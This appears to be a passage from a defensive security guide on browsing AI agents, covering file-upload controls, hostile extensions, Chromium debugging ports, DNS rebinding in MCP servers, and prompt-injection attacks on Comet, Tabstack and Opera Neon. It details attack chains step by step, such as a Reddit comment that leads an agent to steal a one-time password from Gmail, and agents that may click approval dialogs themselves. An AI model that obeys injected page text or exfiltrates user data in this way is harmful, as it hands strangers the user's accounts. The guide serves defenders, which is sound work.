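Playwright tells developers to enable this tool only for trusted MCP clients, the applications that connect to the server. That isn't enough for a browsing agent, because even if Anna's code editor is trustworthy, the script comes from a model that has just read the kettle shop's page. If the model could be misdirected, the tool should stay off, or the whole server should run in a container that holds no sensitive data.

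### A private key and a form about kettles

Suppose the kettle shop's page tells the agent to verify Anna's device by attaching her private key, `/home/anna/.ssh/id_ed25519`, to a price-match form. The agent has an upload tool, and the model follows the instruction. The tool calls `set_input_files` without checking the path, except in the rows about Playwright's MCP server. Each row considers one control by itself.

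| Control | Does the shop get the key? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `--disable-file-system` | Yes | The form uses an ordinary upload field |
| Chromium's sandbox | Yes | The browser process approves the upload |
| `env={}` | Yes | The key is in a file, not an environment variable |
| Policy that blocks `file://` | Yes | The agent never opens the key in a tab |
| Policy that turns off file dialogs | Probably | The automation library attaches the file without a dialog |
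| Playwright MCP's default limits, with an empty directory as the workspace | No | The path is outside the workspace |
| The same limits, with `/home/anna` as the workspace | Yes | The path is inside the workspace |
| Separate account for the browser and Playwright | No | The operating system refuses to open Anna's key |
| Container around the browser only | Possibly | Playwright can read the key on the host and send it |
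| Container around both, without Anna's files | No | The path doesn't exist there |
| Approval that shows the full path | Only if Anna agrees | She can see that the shop is asking for a key |

Of the controls that work, the separate account takes the least effort to set up. On Linux, the developer can create a user called `agent`, run the browser and Playwright as that user, and make sure it can't read Anna's home directory. Private keys usually have permissions that exclude other accounts, but ordinary documents may not. The command `chmod 700 /home/anna` closes the whole directory to other accounts. This covers uploads, local addresses and file commands, because the operating system checks permissions no matter which program opens the file.

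A container is stronger if it holds both programs and has no host mounts (host directories visible inside the container). Anna's files are then not in the container, so a mistake in the program's path checks can't expose them to the agent. The agent's other tools need the same isolation, because a command-line tool running outside the container could still read the key and print it into the conversation with the model.

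Some tasks do need a local file. If Anna wants the agent to attach a taxi receipt to her expenses form, the developer can share one directory with the container, containing only the receipt. Docker can make it read-only:

```
--mount type=bind,src=/srv/agent/receipts,dst=/inputs,readonly
```

The agent can read the receipt but can't alter it or add anything to the directory. It can still send the receipt to the wrong website, because read-only access and path limits restrict which files the agent can use, not where it sends them. The agent program can restrict both by allowing uploads from `/inputs` only while the browser is on the expenses site. It should look up the page's current address itself just before attaching the file, rather than rely on the model for it.

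## Browser extensions that attack or hijack agents

A rule that allows uploads only on the expenses site controls which website receives Anna's receipt, but a browser extension may still read the receipt by running its own script inside the expenses page. Extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, such as filling in passwords or blocking adverts. A malicious extension can change what an agent reads and copy what it types. According to a security company, a malicious extension in one AI browser could also run commands on the user's computer.

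### What an extension may do

Every extension has a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it wants. Some permissions name websites and others name browser features. An extension can ask for access to every website, in which case Chrome warns the user that it can read and change all their data there. With the right permissions, an extension can do the following:

- It can insert a script into each permitted page. The script can read the text, record what anyone types and change what the page shows.
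- With the `cookies` permission, it can read the cookies of permitted sites, including login cookies that a site hides from its own scripts.
- With `webRequest`, it can watch the requests that the browser sends to permitted sites.
- Its background script can fetch pages from permitted sites and read the replies, which the same-origin rule generally forbids to an ordinary page.
- With `debugger`, it can control a tab through the DevTools Protocol, much as an automation library does.
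- With `nativeMessaging`, it can exchange messages with a program on the computer, if that program has registered with the browser and named the extension.

Chromium runs an extension's scripts in sandboxed renderers, so the extension can't directly open a private key or start a command line. But it can get Anna's webmail cookie without escaping the sandbox. It requests the cookie from the browser process, which checks the extension's permissions and returns it. A stronger sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the browser grants the access deliberately.

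A container doesn't help much either, because it holds both the extension and the cookies. Egress rules can stop the extension from sending data to its maker's server, but not from posting it on a permitted site.

Even a non-malicious extension adds some risk. If the kettle shop's page takes over its renderer, the attacker can send messages that appear to come from the extension's script in that page. An extension that trusts those messages may then use its wider permissions for the attacker.

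### What those powers do to an agent

Suppose Anna has installed a coupon extension from a dishonest maker, and it can run on every site. When her agent visits an honest kettle shop, the extension adds a sentence under the price telling the agent to paste her latest order confirmation into the search box. The text appears in the model's next screenshot as if the shop had written it. Neither an allow-list of trusted shops nor encryption prevents this, because the shop is on the list and the extension changes the page after the browser decrypts it.

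People also use AI models through ordinary web pages. If the coupon finder can run on a chatbot's site, it can add an instruction to Anna's message just before she sends it, then remove that instruction from the page. The altered message reaches the chatbot's servers looking like any other from Anna's account. The coupon finder can also copy the whole conversation.

Some assistants appear in a panel at the side of the browser window, and an extension can draw an imitation of this panel inside every page. If a user asks the fake panel how to install a program, the extension could pass the question to a real model and return the answer with one command changed. This trick threatens people who use an assistant by hand, but not an agent that a developer's program runs through Playwright, because that agent has no panel.

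Extensions can also undermine user approvals. If the agent program reads "1 kettle, £30" from the checkout page and asks the user to confirm, an extension can display that text while changing the order to three kettles. The program's final check reads the same page, so the extension may hide the change from that check too. A spending limit on the card would still work, because the extension doesn't control the bank.

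### Comet's built-in extensions

In November 2025 SquareX, a company that sells browser security software, published an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* concerns two extensions that come with the browser: Comet Agentic, which carries out the agent's actions, and Comet Analytics. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, neither extension appears on the browser's extensions page, and users can't disable them. The attack is separate from the prompt-injection flaw that other researchers found in Comet.

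SquareX found that Comet Agentic could call a function named `chrome.perplexity.mcp.addStdioServer`. In the MCP standard, a "stdio" server is a program that the application starts on the same machine, so a function that adds one must be able to start programs. SquareX reported that this function could run any command without asking the user.

SquareX reached it through extension stomping, in which a malicious extension impersonates a trusted one. Chromium recognises an extension by an ID, which it can derive from a public key in the manifest, so copying the key into another extension gives it the same ID. SquareX made an extension that posed as Comet Analytics, and the attack ended with ransomware running on the computer. Chromium's sandbox could not stop the attack because Comet itself provided the route to the operating system.

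Ordinary browsers give extensions more limited access to the computer. The researchers quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) contrast Comet's function with native messaging, which requires explicit registration on the computer and the user's consent.

Perplexity took steps to block the attack but called the research fake, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. Those steps suggest SquareX had found something real, although a company may also block a doubtful attack as a precaution. SquareX has a commercial reason to make AI browsers look dangerous, and the press reports mostly repeat its account.

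Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* quotes a specialist named Litty, who takes a more measured view. He considers built-in extensions a common and acceptable way to add features to a Chromium-based browser. But he thinks nobody should be able to replace a core component from the extensions page, even in developer mode, which lets a user load an extension from a folder.

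His objection also shows that the demonstration needed enough access to turn on developer mode and load a folder. A website can't normally do this, but malware on the computer or a misdirected agent that controls the whole desktop might.

SquareX's other warning is more serious for ordinary users. Perplexity's own website could trigger the function, so an attacker who could run a script on that site might not need a fake extension. SquareX raised this as a possibility and found no evidence that Perplexity had misused the function.

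Chromium's code includes an experimental, potentially sensitive API that gives extensions access to the "actor", Chromium's name for the software that clicks and types for an AI agent. Chromium keeps this API behind a launch flag, `--enable-extension-actor-api`. Browsing agents that don't depend on the API should launch Chromium without the flag.

### Which extensions the flag stops

The `--disable-extensions` flag, which Playwright adds by default, does roughly what its name promises, with some exceptions. Chromium's *extension_service.cc* contains the code that loads extensions when the browser starts. In version 140, with the flag on, it works like this:

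1. Chromium marks extensions as disabled for the session.
2. It starts loading its built-in extensions, called component extensions, without consulting that mark.
3. It goes through the extensions saved in the profile. Each must pass a further check before it can run.
4. It loads any extension that the developer has named in a second flag, `--disable-extensions-except`, and exempts it.
5. It ignores `--load-extension`, which would otherwise load an extension from a folder.

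Chromium also skips the step that sets up external installation, through which company policies and other programs add extensions.

An extension that Anna installed herself, such as the coupon finder, therefore shouldn't run, but component extensions probably will. A separate flag disables some of them, but Chromium's developers meant it for performance tests, not security. In stock Chromium, component extensions come with the browser and add little risk. They matter more in a browser like Comet, where they operate the agent.

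Extensions forced by company policy are harder to predict. With the flag on, a new profile shouldn't receive them, because Chromium hasn't set up external installation. One that is already installed in the profile may still run. Chromium gives forced extensions special treatment elsewhere, such as re-enabling one that an earlier installation had disabled. A developer who has to use a company profile should check which extensions are running instead of relying on the flag.

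The flag should also block an extension that the agent installs during a task, because Chromium applies the same check to every extension it adds. However, Chromium records a new extension in the profile before checking it. If an installation reaches that step, the extension might start the next time someone opens the profile without the flag. Deleting the profile after the task removes this risk.

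Developers can see which extensions loaded by opening `chrome://system` and reading the "extensions" row. This row lists every enabled extension, including component extensions that the normal extensions page leaves out, according to *Extensions in Chromium and where to find them*, a guide from Island, which makes a browser for businesses.

### Why a flag list left it out

Google hadn't removed the `--disable-extensions` flag, although the July 2026 copy of peter.sh's list has no entry for it. The list of 14 October 2026 includes the flag, with the description "Disables extensions."

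The gap is probably due to where the flag is defined. Most extension flags have their text in `switches.cc`, but Chromium 139 defines this one in the accompanying header file, `switches.h`, which usually holds only the flags' names. A program that collected flags only from `.cc` files would have missed it.

An unofficial list is therefore poor evidence that Chromium has removed a flag. The `chrome://version` page shows the command line the browser received, but Chromium generally ignores flags it doesn't support, so a flag listed there may have no effect. To test this flag, a developer can install a harmless extension in a spare profile, restart the browser with the flag and check `chrome://system` again.

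### Loading extensions from the command line

Google has removed some related flags, but only from its branded Chrome. In *RFC*, Dunk (March 2025) asked developers how they used `--load-extension`, because malicious software was using it to add extensions to people's browsers. He wrote that allowing the flag only in developer mode wouldn't be enough, because software could too easily bypass that restriction.

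The following month, Chen (2025) announced in *PSA* that Chrome 137 would drop the flag. In a second notice that June, Chen announced that Chrome 139 would also drop `--disable-extensions-except` and `--extensions-on-chrome-urls`. A developer asked in reply whether `--disable-extensions` would be removed too, but it was still in Chromium more than a year later.

All three flags still work in Chromium and Chrome for Testing, the builds that automation libraries usually download. Most agents built on those libraries therefore don't benefit from Google's change, though they would if they used ordinary Chrome, for example through Playwright's `channel="chrome"` option.

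The benefit is modest in any case, because a web page can't choose the browser's launch flags and an attacker first needs some other way to run commands. If the agent has a command-line tool, the kettle shop's text might persuade it to download a folder and restart the browser with `--load-extension`.

Regardless of brand, Chromium 140 also ignores `--load-extension` if an administrator has blocked command-line extensions by policy, or if the profile uses Enhanced Safe Browsing, Google's stricter protection against dangerous sites.

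Testers still need to load extensions, so Google offered them other methods. Chrome for Developers' *What's happening in Chrome Extensions, June 2025* (2025) describes improvements that Google contributed to Puppeteer for this purpose. Some newer methods install an extension through a debugging connection after the browser has started. Developers often copy launch commands from test projects, so they should look for these flags before giving the browser to an agent:

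| Flag | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `--load-extension` | The browser loads an extension from a folder |
| `--enable-unsafe-extension-debugging` | A program connected through the debugging pipe can install and remove extensions |
| `--disable-extensions-file-access-check` | Extensions can insert scripts into `file://` pages without the user's consent |
| `--extensions-on-chrome-urls` | Extensions that request access can run scripts on Chromium's internal pages |
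| `--allowlisted-extension-id` | One extension joins every list of extensions allowed to use restricted permissions |

Extensions loaded from a folder also get file access by default, while users normally have to turn it on for other extensions. If such an extension has permission for `file://` pages, it could read Anna's tax return whenever the agent opens the return in a tab.

### What developers lose with the flag

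The flag disables useful extensions along with harmful ones. Without its password manager, an agent can't fill in a login form automatically. This is often an advantage, because a misdirected agent then has fewer accounts to misuse. If the task needs a login, the agent program can type the password itself, only on the correct site, without showing it to the model.

Losing a content blocker is a clearer drawback, because adverts can carry exploits or injected text and a blocker keeps many of them away from the agent. 9to5Google (2026) reports that no supported version of Chrome allows extensions that use Manifest V2, the older format that many blockers relied on, though other Chromium browsers may keep it. Developers who use the flag can instead block known advertising domains at the proxy, where a hostile extension can't turn the blocking off.

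The flag can't be used with an agent that is itself an extension, such as Claude for Chrome. Many of its users will have it in their everyday browser alongside whatever other extensions they have installed, and they have to limit those in another way.

### A fresh profile or a managed allow-list

A fresh profile starts without Anna's existing extensions. She can create one, install only Claude for Chrome in it, and keep it for agent tasks. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require an administrator.

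Extensions may still get into the new profile. If Anna signs in to Chrome and turns on sync, Chrome may copy her old ones into it. The agent may also be able to install new ones, because the profile doesn't block installation. Chrome asks the user to confirm an extension, but an agent that controls the desktop can click the button.

A managed allow-list prevents this. An administrator sets it through browser policies, for example:

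```json
{
  "ExtensionInstallBlocklist": ["*"],
  "ExtensionInstallAllowlist": ["EXTENSION_ID"],
  "ExtensionInstallTypeBlocklist": ["command_line"]
}
```

The first line blocks every extension, the second exempts one ID, and the third stops `--load-extension`. Chrome applies machine-wide policies to every profile, so on Anna's own laptop these lines would also disable the extensions in her everyday profile. A virtual machine with its own copy of Chrome avoids that.

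| Source of the extension | `--disable-extensions` | Fresh profile | Managed allow-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in Anna's profile | Blocked | Absent, unless sync restores it | Blocked unless listed |
| Forced by company policy | Not newly installed, but an existing one may run | Installed | Installed |
| Built into the browser | Probably runs | Runs | Runs |
| Installed later by the agent | Should be blocked | Allowed | Blocked unless listed |

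An allow-list depends on the allowed extensions staying safe. If an extension's maker sells it, or an attacker takes over the maker's account, the next update may contain hostile code under the same ID. If an update requires more permissions, Chromium can disable the extension until the user agrees, but that doesn't help if the extension could already read every site. The `ExtensionSettings` policy can reduce the damage by keeping extensions off particular sites, such as the user's webmail.

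Allow-lists identify extensions by ID, so they may also fail to stop an attack like SquareX's on Comet, which impersonated a trusted extension. Administrators should therefore also block developer mode on machines where an agent controls the desktop.

For an agent that runs through Playwright or Puppeteer, a fresh profile and `--disable-extensions` work well together and have almost no drawbacks. The developer should add an extension only if the task requires it, and should limit its access to the sites it needs. Claude for Chrome and similar agents should run in a separate profile, with an allow-list wherever an administrator can set one.

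## The remote debugging port and the logged-in profile

Playwright and Puppeteer control Chromium through the DevTools Protocol, which extensions with the `debugger` permission also use. Chromium's developers made it for inspecting and testing web pages, so it gives a connected program almost complete control of the browser. An attacker who gets this connection can take every login in the agent's profile without exploiting a browser bug or misleading the model.

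### Commands through a pipe or a port

The protocol consists of short messages in JSON, a text format for structured data. To open the kettle shop's page, an automation library sends a message like this:

```json
{"id": 1, "method": "Page.navigate", "params": {"url": "https://kettles.example"}}
```

Any program connected to Chromium's remote debugging port can click, type, take screenshots, run JavaScript in any page and attach files to upload fields. Chromium also lets it use `Storage.getCookies` to read all the browser's cookies, including login cookies that websites hide from their own scripts. According to *Return of the Cookie Monster* (Gomez, 2026), a connected program can also access the user's browsing history and saved passwords.

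The program that starts the browser chooses how to send these commands:

- `--remote-debugging-pipe` uses a pipe, a private channel between a program and another program that it starts. Playwright normally uses this option.
- `--remote-debugging-port=9222` opens a network port on the same machine. Puppeteer and Selenium normally use a port, with a number that changes at each launch.

Other programs can't simply connect to the pipe, but any program on the machine can connect to the port, which has no password. The control address contains a long random identifier, but a program can get the whole address by requesting `/json/version` from the same port.

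In Chromium's source code, the port listens only on the loopback address `127.0.0.1`, or on its IPv6 equivalent if that fails. This blocks connections from other machines, but not from other users of the same machine. Tal (2021), in *Security issue with "--remote-debugging-port" when using Selenium C# + ChromeDriver*, described a product that ran many customers' Chrome sessions on one server. A customer could find another session's port by trying numbers in turn, then connect to it at `localhost`. Using a pipe instead of a port, or running each session in a separate container, avoids this problem.

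### Why the sandbox doesn't cover this channel

The browser process receives the debugging commands and carries them out with the user's rights. Chromium's sandbox restricts renderers, and site isolation checks what renderers request. A debugging program is outside the browser, so neither defence applies to it. It can get cookies that the browser process should refuse to give a compromised renderer for another site.

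The sandbox helps keep a compromised renderer away from the port, since on Linux the renderer has no network connection of its own. With `--no-sandbox`, the attacker's code can connect to the port and get every cookie from the browser, already decrypted.

### How a cookie replaces a password

When Anna logs in to a website, the site gives her browser a login cookie containing a long random value. The value identifies a session, which is the server's record that the visitor is Anna, so the site doesn't ask for her password again.

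A thief who copies the cookie into another browser can therefore read Anna's mail without her password, and usually without a code from her phone, because Anna has already entered it. The cookie generally works until the session expires or the site ends it, for example when Anna logs out. Deleting the profile removes only Anna's copy of the cookie, so the thief's copy still works.

Playwright's MCP server can hide a password from the model with its `--secrets` option. This doesn't protect the session that starts after the login.

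Some websites bind a session to one device. The browser has to prove that it holds a private key stored on that computer, so a stolen cookie soon stops working elsewhere. But Gomez points out that an attacker with a debugging connection can bypass this protection by using the victim's own browser.

### What Chrome 136 changed

Google restricted remote debugging in Chrome in 2025 because of infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords and cookies from infected computers. The year before, Google had introduced App-Bound Encryption, which makes it harder for other programs on a Windows computer to decrypt Chrome's cookies. Thieves then used the debugging port more often, according to *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025). An infostealer could start Chrome with the user's profile and the debugging flag, then request the cookies, which Chrome would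 decrypt.

Since version 136, Chrome has ignored both `--remote-debugging-port` and `--remote-debugging-pipe` when it uses its default data directory, the folder that holds the user's everyday profiles. A developer who wants to debug Chrome has to choose another directory:

```
google-chrome --remote-debugging-port=9222 \
  --user-data-dir=/srv/agent/chrome
```

A new directory contains no logins. Chrome also uses a different encryption key for it, which should stop a thief from copying Anna's data there and having Chrome decrypt it. Creating a second profile from Chrome's menu doesn't make the flags work, because Chrome keeps that profile in the default directory.

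Most agents that run through an automation library get no benefit from the change, just as they get none from Google's removal of the extension flags. In Chromium's source code from August 2026, the check applies only to Google's branded Chrome on Windows, macOS and Linux. Chrome for Testing, which Harris recommends for browser automation, keeps the old behaviour.

Even branded Chrome checks only the location of the user data, not its contents. JetBrains' *Javascript Debugger*, a help page for the company's programming tools, advises developers who want their usual Chrome set-up while debugging to save their user data in a custom directory. If they log in to their accounts in that profile, any program that connects to the debugging port can take those logins.

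The change also doesn't stop malware already running on the computer from opening a debugging connection in a live Chrome, as Gomez shows. It blocks an easy method of theft, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to protect an agent's browser, which has to accept a debugging connection to work.

### Permission to join a running Chrome

Nine months after announcing that restriction, Google gave agents a new way into the everyday profile. Chrome for Developers' *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes how a coding agent can connect to a Chrome window that the user already has open:

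1. The user turns on remote debugging at `chrome://inspect/#remote-debugging`. It is off by default.
2. The agent's MCP server, started with `--autoConnect`, requests a connection.
3. Chrome shows a dialog, and the user clicks "Allow". The dialog appears again for each new debugging session.
4. During the session, Chrome displays a banner saying that automated test software controls the browser.

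The feature needs Chrome 144 or later, according to Chrome for Developers' *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*. In Chromium's code, this approval mode skips the check on the default directory, so it restores the access that Chrome 136 removed, but with a person's consent. The mode also turns off `/json/version` and the other addresses that list what a program can connect to.

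The user's approval covers the whole connection. Once Anna clicks "Allow", the agent can access all the data in her profile, including her open tabs and cookies, and Google tells users to choose only agents they trust. But text on the kettle shop's site can misdirect even a trusted agent. Anna could approve a session to fix a broken button and get no second dialog when that text leads the agent to open her webmail.

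An agent that controls the whole desktop might also click "Allow" itself. If someone starts Chrome with a working debugging flag, no dialog appears, because the flag takes precedence over the approval mode. A company can turn off the port, the pipe and the approval mode on its employees' computers by setting the `RemoteDebuggingAllowed` policy to false.

Google writes that auto-connect lets an agent "bypass sandbox limitations", meaning the limits of a separate browser without the user's logins. Chromium's own sandbox stays on.

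### A web page that reaches the agent's control server

Some agents have a second control channel. Playwright's MCP server can exchange messages with the AI application over a private channel, but a developer can also make it listen on a network port, such as 8931. Before version 0.0.40, a hostile web page could send commands to that port.

NVD's *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, identifies the method as DNS rebinding. DNS translates domain names into IP addresses. In a rebinding attack, the owner of a domain changes its IP address after a victim's browser has loaded a page from it. The kettle shop could have used the flaw like this:

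1. Anna opens `http://kettles.example:8931`. DNS returns the address of the shop's server, and the page loads.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record to the loopback address `127.0.0.1`.
3. A script on the page sends a request to `http://kettles.example:8931/mcp`. The browser looks up the domain again and connects to Playwright's server on Anna's computer.
4. The scheme, host and port still match the page's own, so the same-origin rule lets the script read the reply and send further commands.

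The attack works because the same-origin rule compares domain names, not IP addresses. Anna could have opened the page in her everyday browser while the agent worked in another, and the model might never have seen the page. The shop could then have used the server's tools in the agent's browser, with whatever logins that browser held. The security company VulnCheck scored the flaw 7.2 out of 10.

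The fix checks the Host header, where a browser puts the domain name it is trying to reach. In step 3 the header still contains `kettles.example`, even though the request goes to Anna's computer. According to the security company Miggo, the corrected server compares the header with a list of allowed hosts and rejects requests for any other host with a 403 error.

Chromium's debugging port already had a similar check. *check Host header for being IP or localhost when connecting over RDP* (Feldman, 2018) added it in March 2018, and the port now rejects requests whose Host header contains an ordinary domain name.

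Other MCP servers had the same weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) reports that MCP's TypeScript development kit left rebinding protection off by default. The Python kit had a similar flaw, and its version 1.23.0 turned on protection for servers that developers create in the usual way on a local address. According to GitLab, the flaw didn't affect servers that use `stdio`, MCP's private channel between a program and the server it starts. Developers should use `stdio` whenever the AI application and the server run on the same machine.

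### Flags that let more programs connect

The debugging port accepts commands over WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages. The same-origin rule doesn't stop a page from opening a WebSocket to another site, so the receiving program has to check the Origin header, which identifies the page's site. Chromium has rejected unlisted origins since version 111, released in 2023.

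The developer lmvco reported the resulting error after an update broke an Android debugging set-up. The error message includes two options, allowing one origin by name or using `--remote-allow-origins=*` to allow them all. The wildcard is tempting because it removes the error for any origin.

With the wildcard, a script on the kettle shop's page can take control of the browser if it has the random identifier in the control address. The same-origin rule should stop the script from reading the identifier at `/json/version`. But an agent that can visit any address could open `/json/version` in a tab, and text on the shop's page could lead it to paste the identifier into a form. The script could then connect and read every cookie in the profile. Playwright and Puppeteer don't need this flag, so a developer who finds it in a launch command can usually delete it.

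The Host and Origin checks are meant to stop web pages. An attacker's own program can get past them by using an IP address in the Host header and omitting the Origin header. The port's main protection against other machines is that it listens only on a loopback address. Developers who run the browser and the agent program in separate containers often work around this by adding a forwarding program that accepts outside connections and passes them to the port. Anyone who can reach the forwarder can then control the browser. Chromium's cut-down headless build also has a flag, `--remote-debugging-address`, that can open the port to the network directly.

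If a developer needs a forwarder, Docker's option `-p 127.0.0.1:9222:9222` makes it available only on the host, while `-p 9222:9222` normally opens it on all the host's network addresses. It is safer to run the automation library in the browser's container, connect it to the browser through a pipe, and let the agent program request only a few specific actions.

Playwright's MCP server has equivalent options. Playwright's *Configuration* suggests `--host 0.0.0.0` for containers, which makes the server listen on every network interface. Setting `--allowed-hosts` to `*` turns off the check that fixed CVE-2025-9611. Anyone who can reach the server can then use its tools, including `browser_run_code_unsafe` if it is enabled. `--shared-browser-context` puts every connected client in one browser session with the same logins.

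### What each profile exposes

Suppose an attacker gets control of the debugging connection while Anna's agent is comparing kettle prices. What they can take depends on the profile:

| | Everyday profile | Separate profile with one login | Empty temporary profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login cookies | Those of every site where Anna is logged in | Those of one site | None |
| Saved passwords | All that Chrome holds for her | None, unless someone saved one there | None |
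| History | Anna's own browsing | Earlier agent tasks | The current task |
| Actions in Anna's name | Anything her accounts allow | Anything that one account allows | None that need a login |
| Left on disk afterwards | Everything | The login and the history | Nothing, once the program deletes the profile |

If the profile is logged in to Anna's Google account or her employer's single sign-on, the attacker can use that login to enter many other services. For an expenses task, the agent should log in directly to the expenses site, preferably with an account that can submit claims but not approve them.

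A separate profile can also collect logins over time. Playwright's MCP server keeps cookies between sessions by default, according to Playwright's *Profile & State*. It creates a different profile for each workspace, but tasks in the same workspace share one. If Anna's agent files her expenses on Monday and compares kettles in the same workspace on Tuesday, it may start the kettle task already logged in to the expenses system.

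The `--isolated` option prevents this by keeping the profile in memory and starting each session without saved data. If a task needs a login, the developer can load one from a file with `--storage-state`. The file should come from a browser that was logged in only to the site the task needs, because it can otherwise contain cookies for other sites.

An empty profile protects Anna's accounts but not her computer or network. The attacker can still make the browser open local files or internal websites, unless outer isolation and egress rules block access to them.

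For the kettle comparison, the agent should use an empty temporary profile. For expenses, it should use an isolated session with one login, and log out before the browser closes so that any stolen copy of the cookie stops working. Anna's everyday profile is best kept for debugging sessions she watches, on websites she trusts.

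## Prompt injection in Perplexity's Comet browser

The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser works in the user's logged-in profile. It can read the page and the browsing history, and can click and type much as the user would. In August 2025, two employees of Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that a Reddit comment could make the assistant give a stranger access to the user's Perplexity account.

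### From a Reddit comment to a stolen account

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a demonstration that starts with an ordinary Reddit post. An attacker had written instructions in a comment and put them behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it. The user opened the post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. The attack then ran like this:

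1. Comet sent part of the page's text to its model, including the covered comment. The model treated the instructions in the comment as if the user had given them.
2. The agent opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read the email address there.
3. It went to Perplexity's login page under a slightly different address, with a dot after the domain name, and asked to log in with that email address. Perplexity sent a one-time password by email.
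4. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
5. It posted the email address and the password on Reddit, as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker could now log in to Perplexity as the user, who had done nothing after asking for a summary.

The trailing dot in step 3 matters because a browser treats `perplexity.ai` and `perplexity.ai.` as different hosts and doesn't send the login cookie for one to the other. The attacker relied on this to make the site show the agent a login form even though the user was already logged in.

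The agent sent the data out in a Reddit reply, so the attacker didn't need a server. Egress rules that blocked every unknown destination would have allowed the reply, because Reddit was the site the user wanted to read. The attack would have failed at step 2 if the agent had been able to reach only Reddit, or if the profile had held no other logins.

### What each protection did

Nothing in the attack broke the browser's security rules.

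| What happened | Protection involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Reddit page loaded | Sandbox | It confined the page's code, but the comment was only text |
| Comet sent the page to its model | None | The same-origin rule limits a page's scripts, and the assistant is part of the browser |
| The agent opened the account page | Site isolation | The page loaded separately from Reddit, with the user's Perplexity cookies |
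| The agent asked for a one-time password | Cookie and same-origin rules | The address with the dot counted as a new host and got no login cookie |
| The agent read Gmail | Site isolation and the same-origin rule | Reddit's scripts still couldn't read the mail, but the agent could |
| The agent replied on Reddit | Same-origin rule | Reddit's own page sent the comment to Reddit |

The two launch flags in OpenAI's 2025 sample wouldn't have helped either. `--disable-file-system` would have blocked nothing, because the attack used no local files or page storage. The attack also used no user-installed extensions. Comet's assistant depends on built-in extensions, which SquareX later attacked, but `--disable-extensions` generally leaves those running.

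Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin rule "effectively useless" against this attack, because the agent can read one site and act on another with the user's logins. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to write hostile pages and test them on an agent in a live browser. Finding a page that works may therefore take little manual effort.

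### Why a model obeys a web page

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one long text. The developer can mark where the page begins and tell the model to ignore any commands after that point. But the marks and the warning are also text, and training only makes the model more likely to follow them. Chromium's browser process can check a renderer against its record of which site it loaded there, but a model has no comparable record of who wrote each sentence.

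Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes a 2026 example of prompt injection. Brave asked Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses the web on behalf of AI agents, to summarise a page containing invisible instructions. The agent went to a form on another site, pasted in its conversation with the user and submitted it. In its written reasoning, the model described the hidden text as directions for producing the summary. It didn't identify any conflict with the task or ask for confirmation.

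In April 2025, before Comet's launch, Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack the browser. The company's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five exploits. Each sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker when the user asked for a summary of a page. Comet's agent was more likely to obey text that posed as a security check, a system message, a request from the user or guidance on how to summarise the page.

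One of the five attacks contained a fake warning with three accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and the attack failed. A defence that passes a test with one wording may therefore fail against a nearly identical one.

Several of the exploits also used a redirect. The hostile page sent the agent to what looked like another page on the attacker's site, and that page forwarded the browser to Gmail. Checking only the address the model had chosen would not have detected this, so a program also has to check the address where the browser ends up.

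### Perplexity's fixes and Brave's later findings

Perplexity's head of security, Kyle Polley, says the Trail of Bits audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Events in the following months suggest that the company fixed particular gaps but not the underlying weakness.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Trail of Bits takes Gmail messages from Comet |
| 25 July | Brave reports the Reddit attack to Perplexity |
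| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave tells Perplexity that it will publish in a week |
| 13 August | In Brave's final test, the flaw appears to be gone |
| 20 August | Brave publishes the attack |
| 1 October | Brave reports a new attack through screenshots |
| 21 October | Brave publishes the screenshot attack |

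After the August publication, Brave tested Comet again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and reported the problem a second time.

The October attack targeted a feature that lets users ask questions about screenshots they take. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, hid instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice but Comet could read. A filter that only examined the page's HTML would have missed them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, couldn't tell from Brave's post whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw.

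Attackers can also put the instructions in a link. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) relays a report about CometJacking, an attack found by the security company LayerX. The link opened Comet with an instruction hidden in a URL parameter. This instruction told the agent to search its memory and connected services, such as the user's email and calendar, instead of the web. The attacker had to get the link to the user but didn't need the user's password.

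Other AI browsers had similar flaws. Brave found that Fellou resisted some hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones, and that just asking it to visit a page sent the page's content to its model. In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib explain how fully transparent text got Opera Neon's agent to copy the user's email address from an Opera account page to an attacker's server. Opera first closed Brave's report as "Not Applicable", then said it had done so by accident. It had a working fix a week after the report.

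Mozilla took 19 days to confirm its fix for Tabstack. According to Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents*, the company added isolation boundaries to the engine that runs the agent. Brave tested the fix and found that it worked.

Perplexity has added several defences since the summer of 2025. Evoke Security (2025) reports that Comet now asks users before it sends an email, changes a calendar or places an order, and warns them when it detects something suspicious. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* adds that users can see a record of the assistant's steps.

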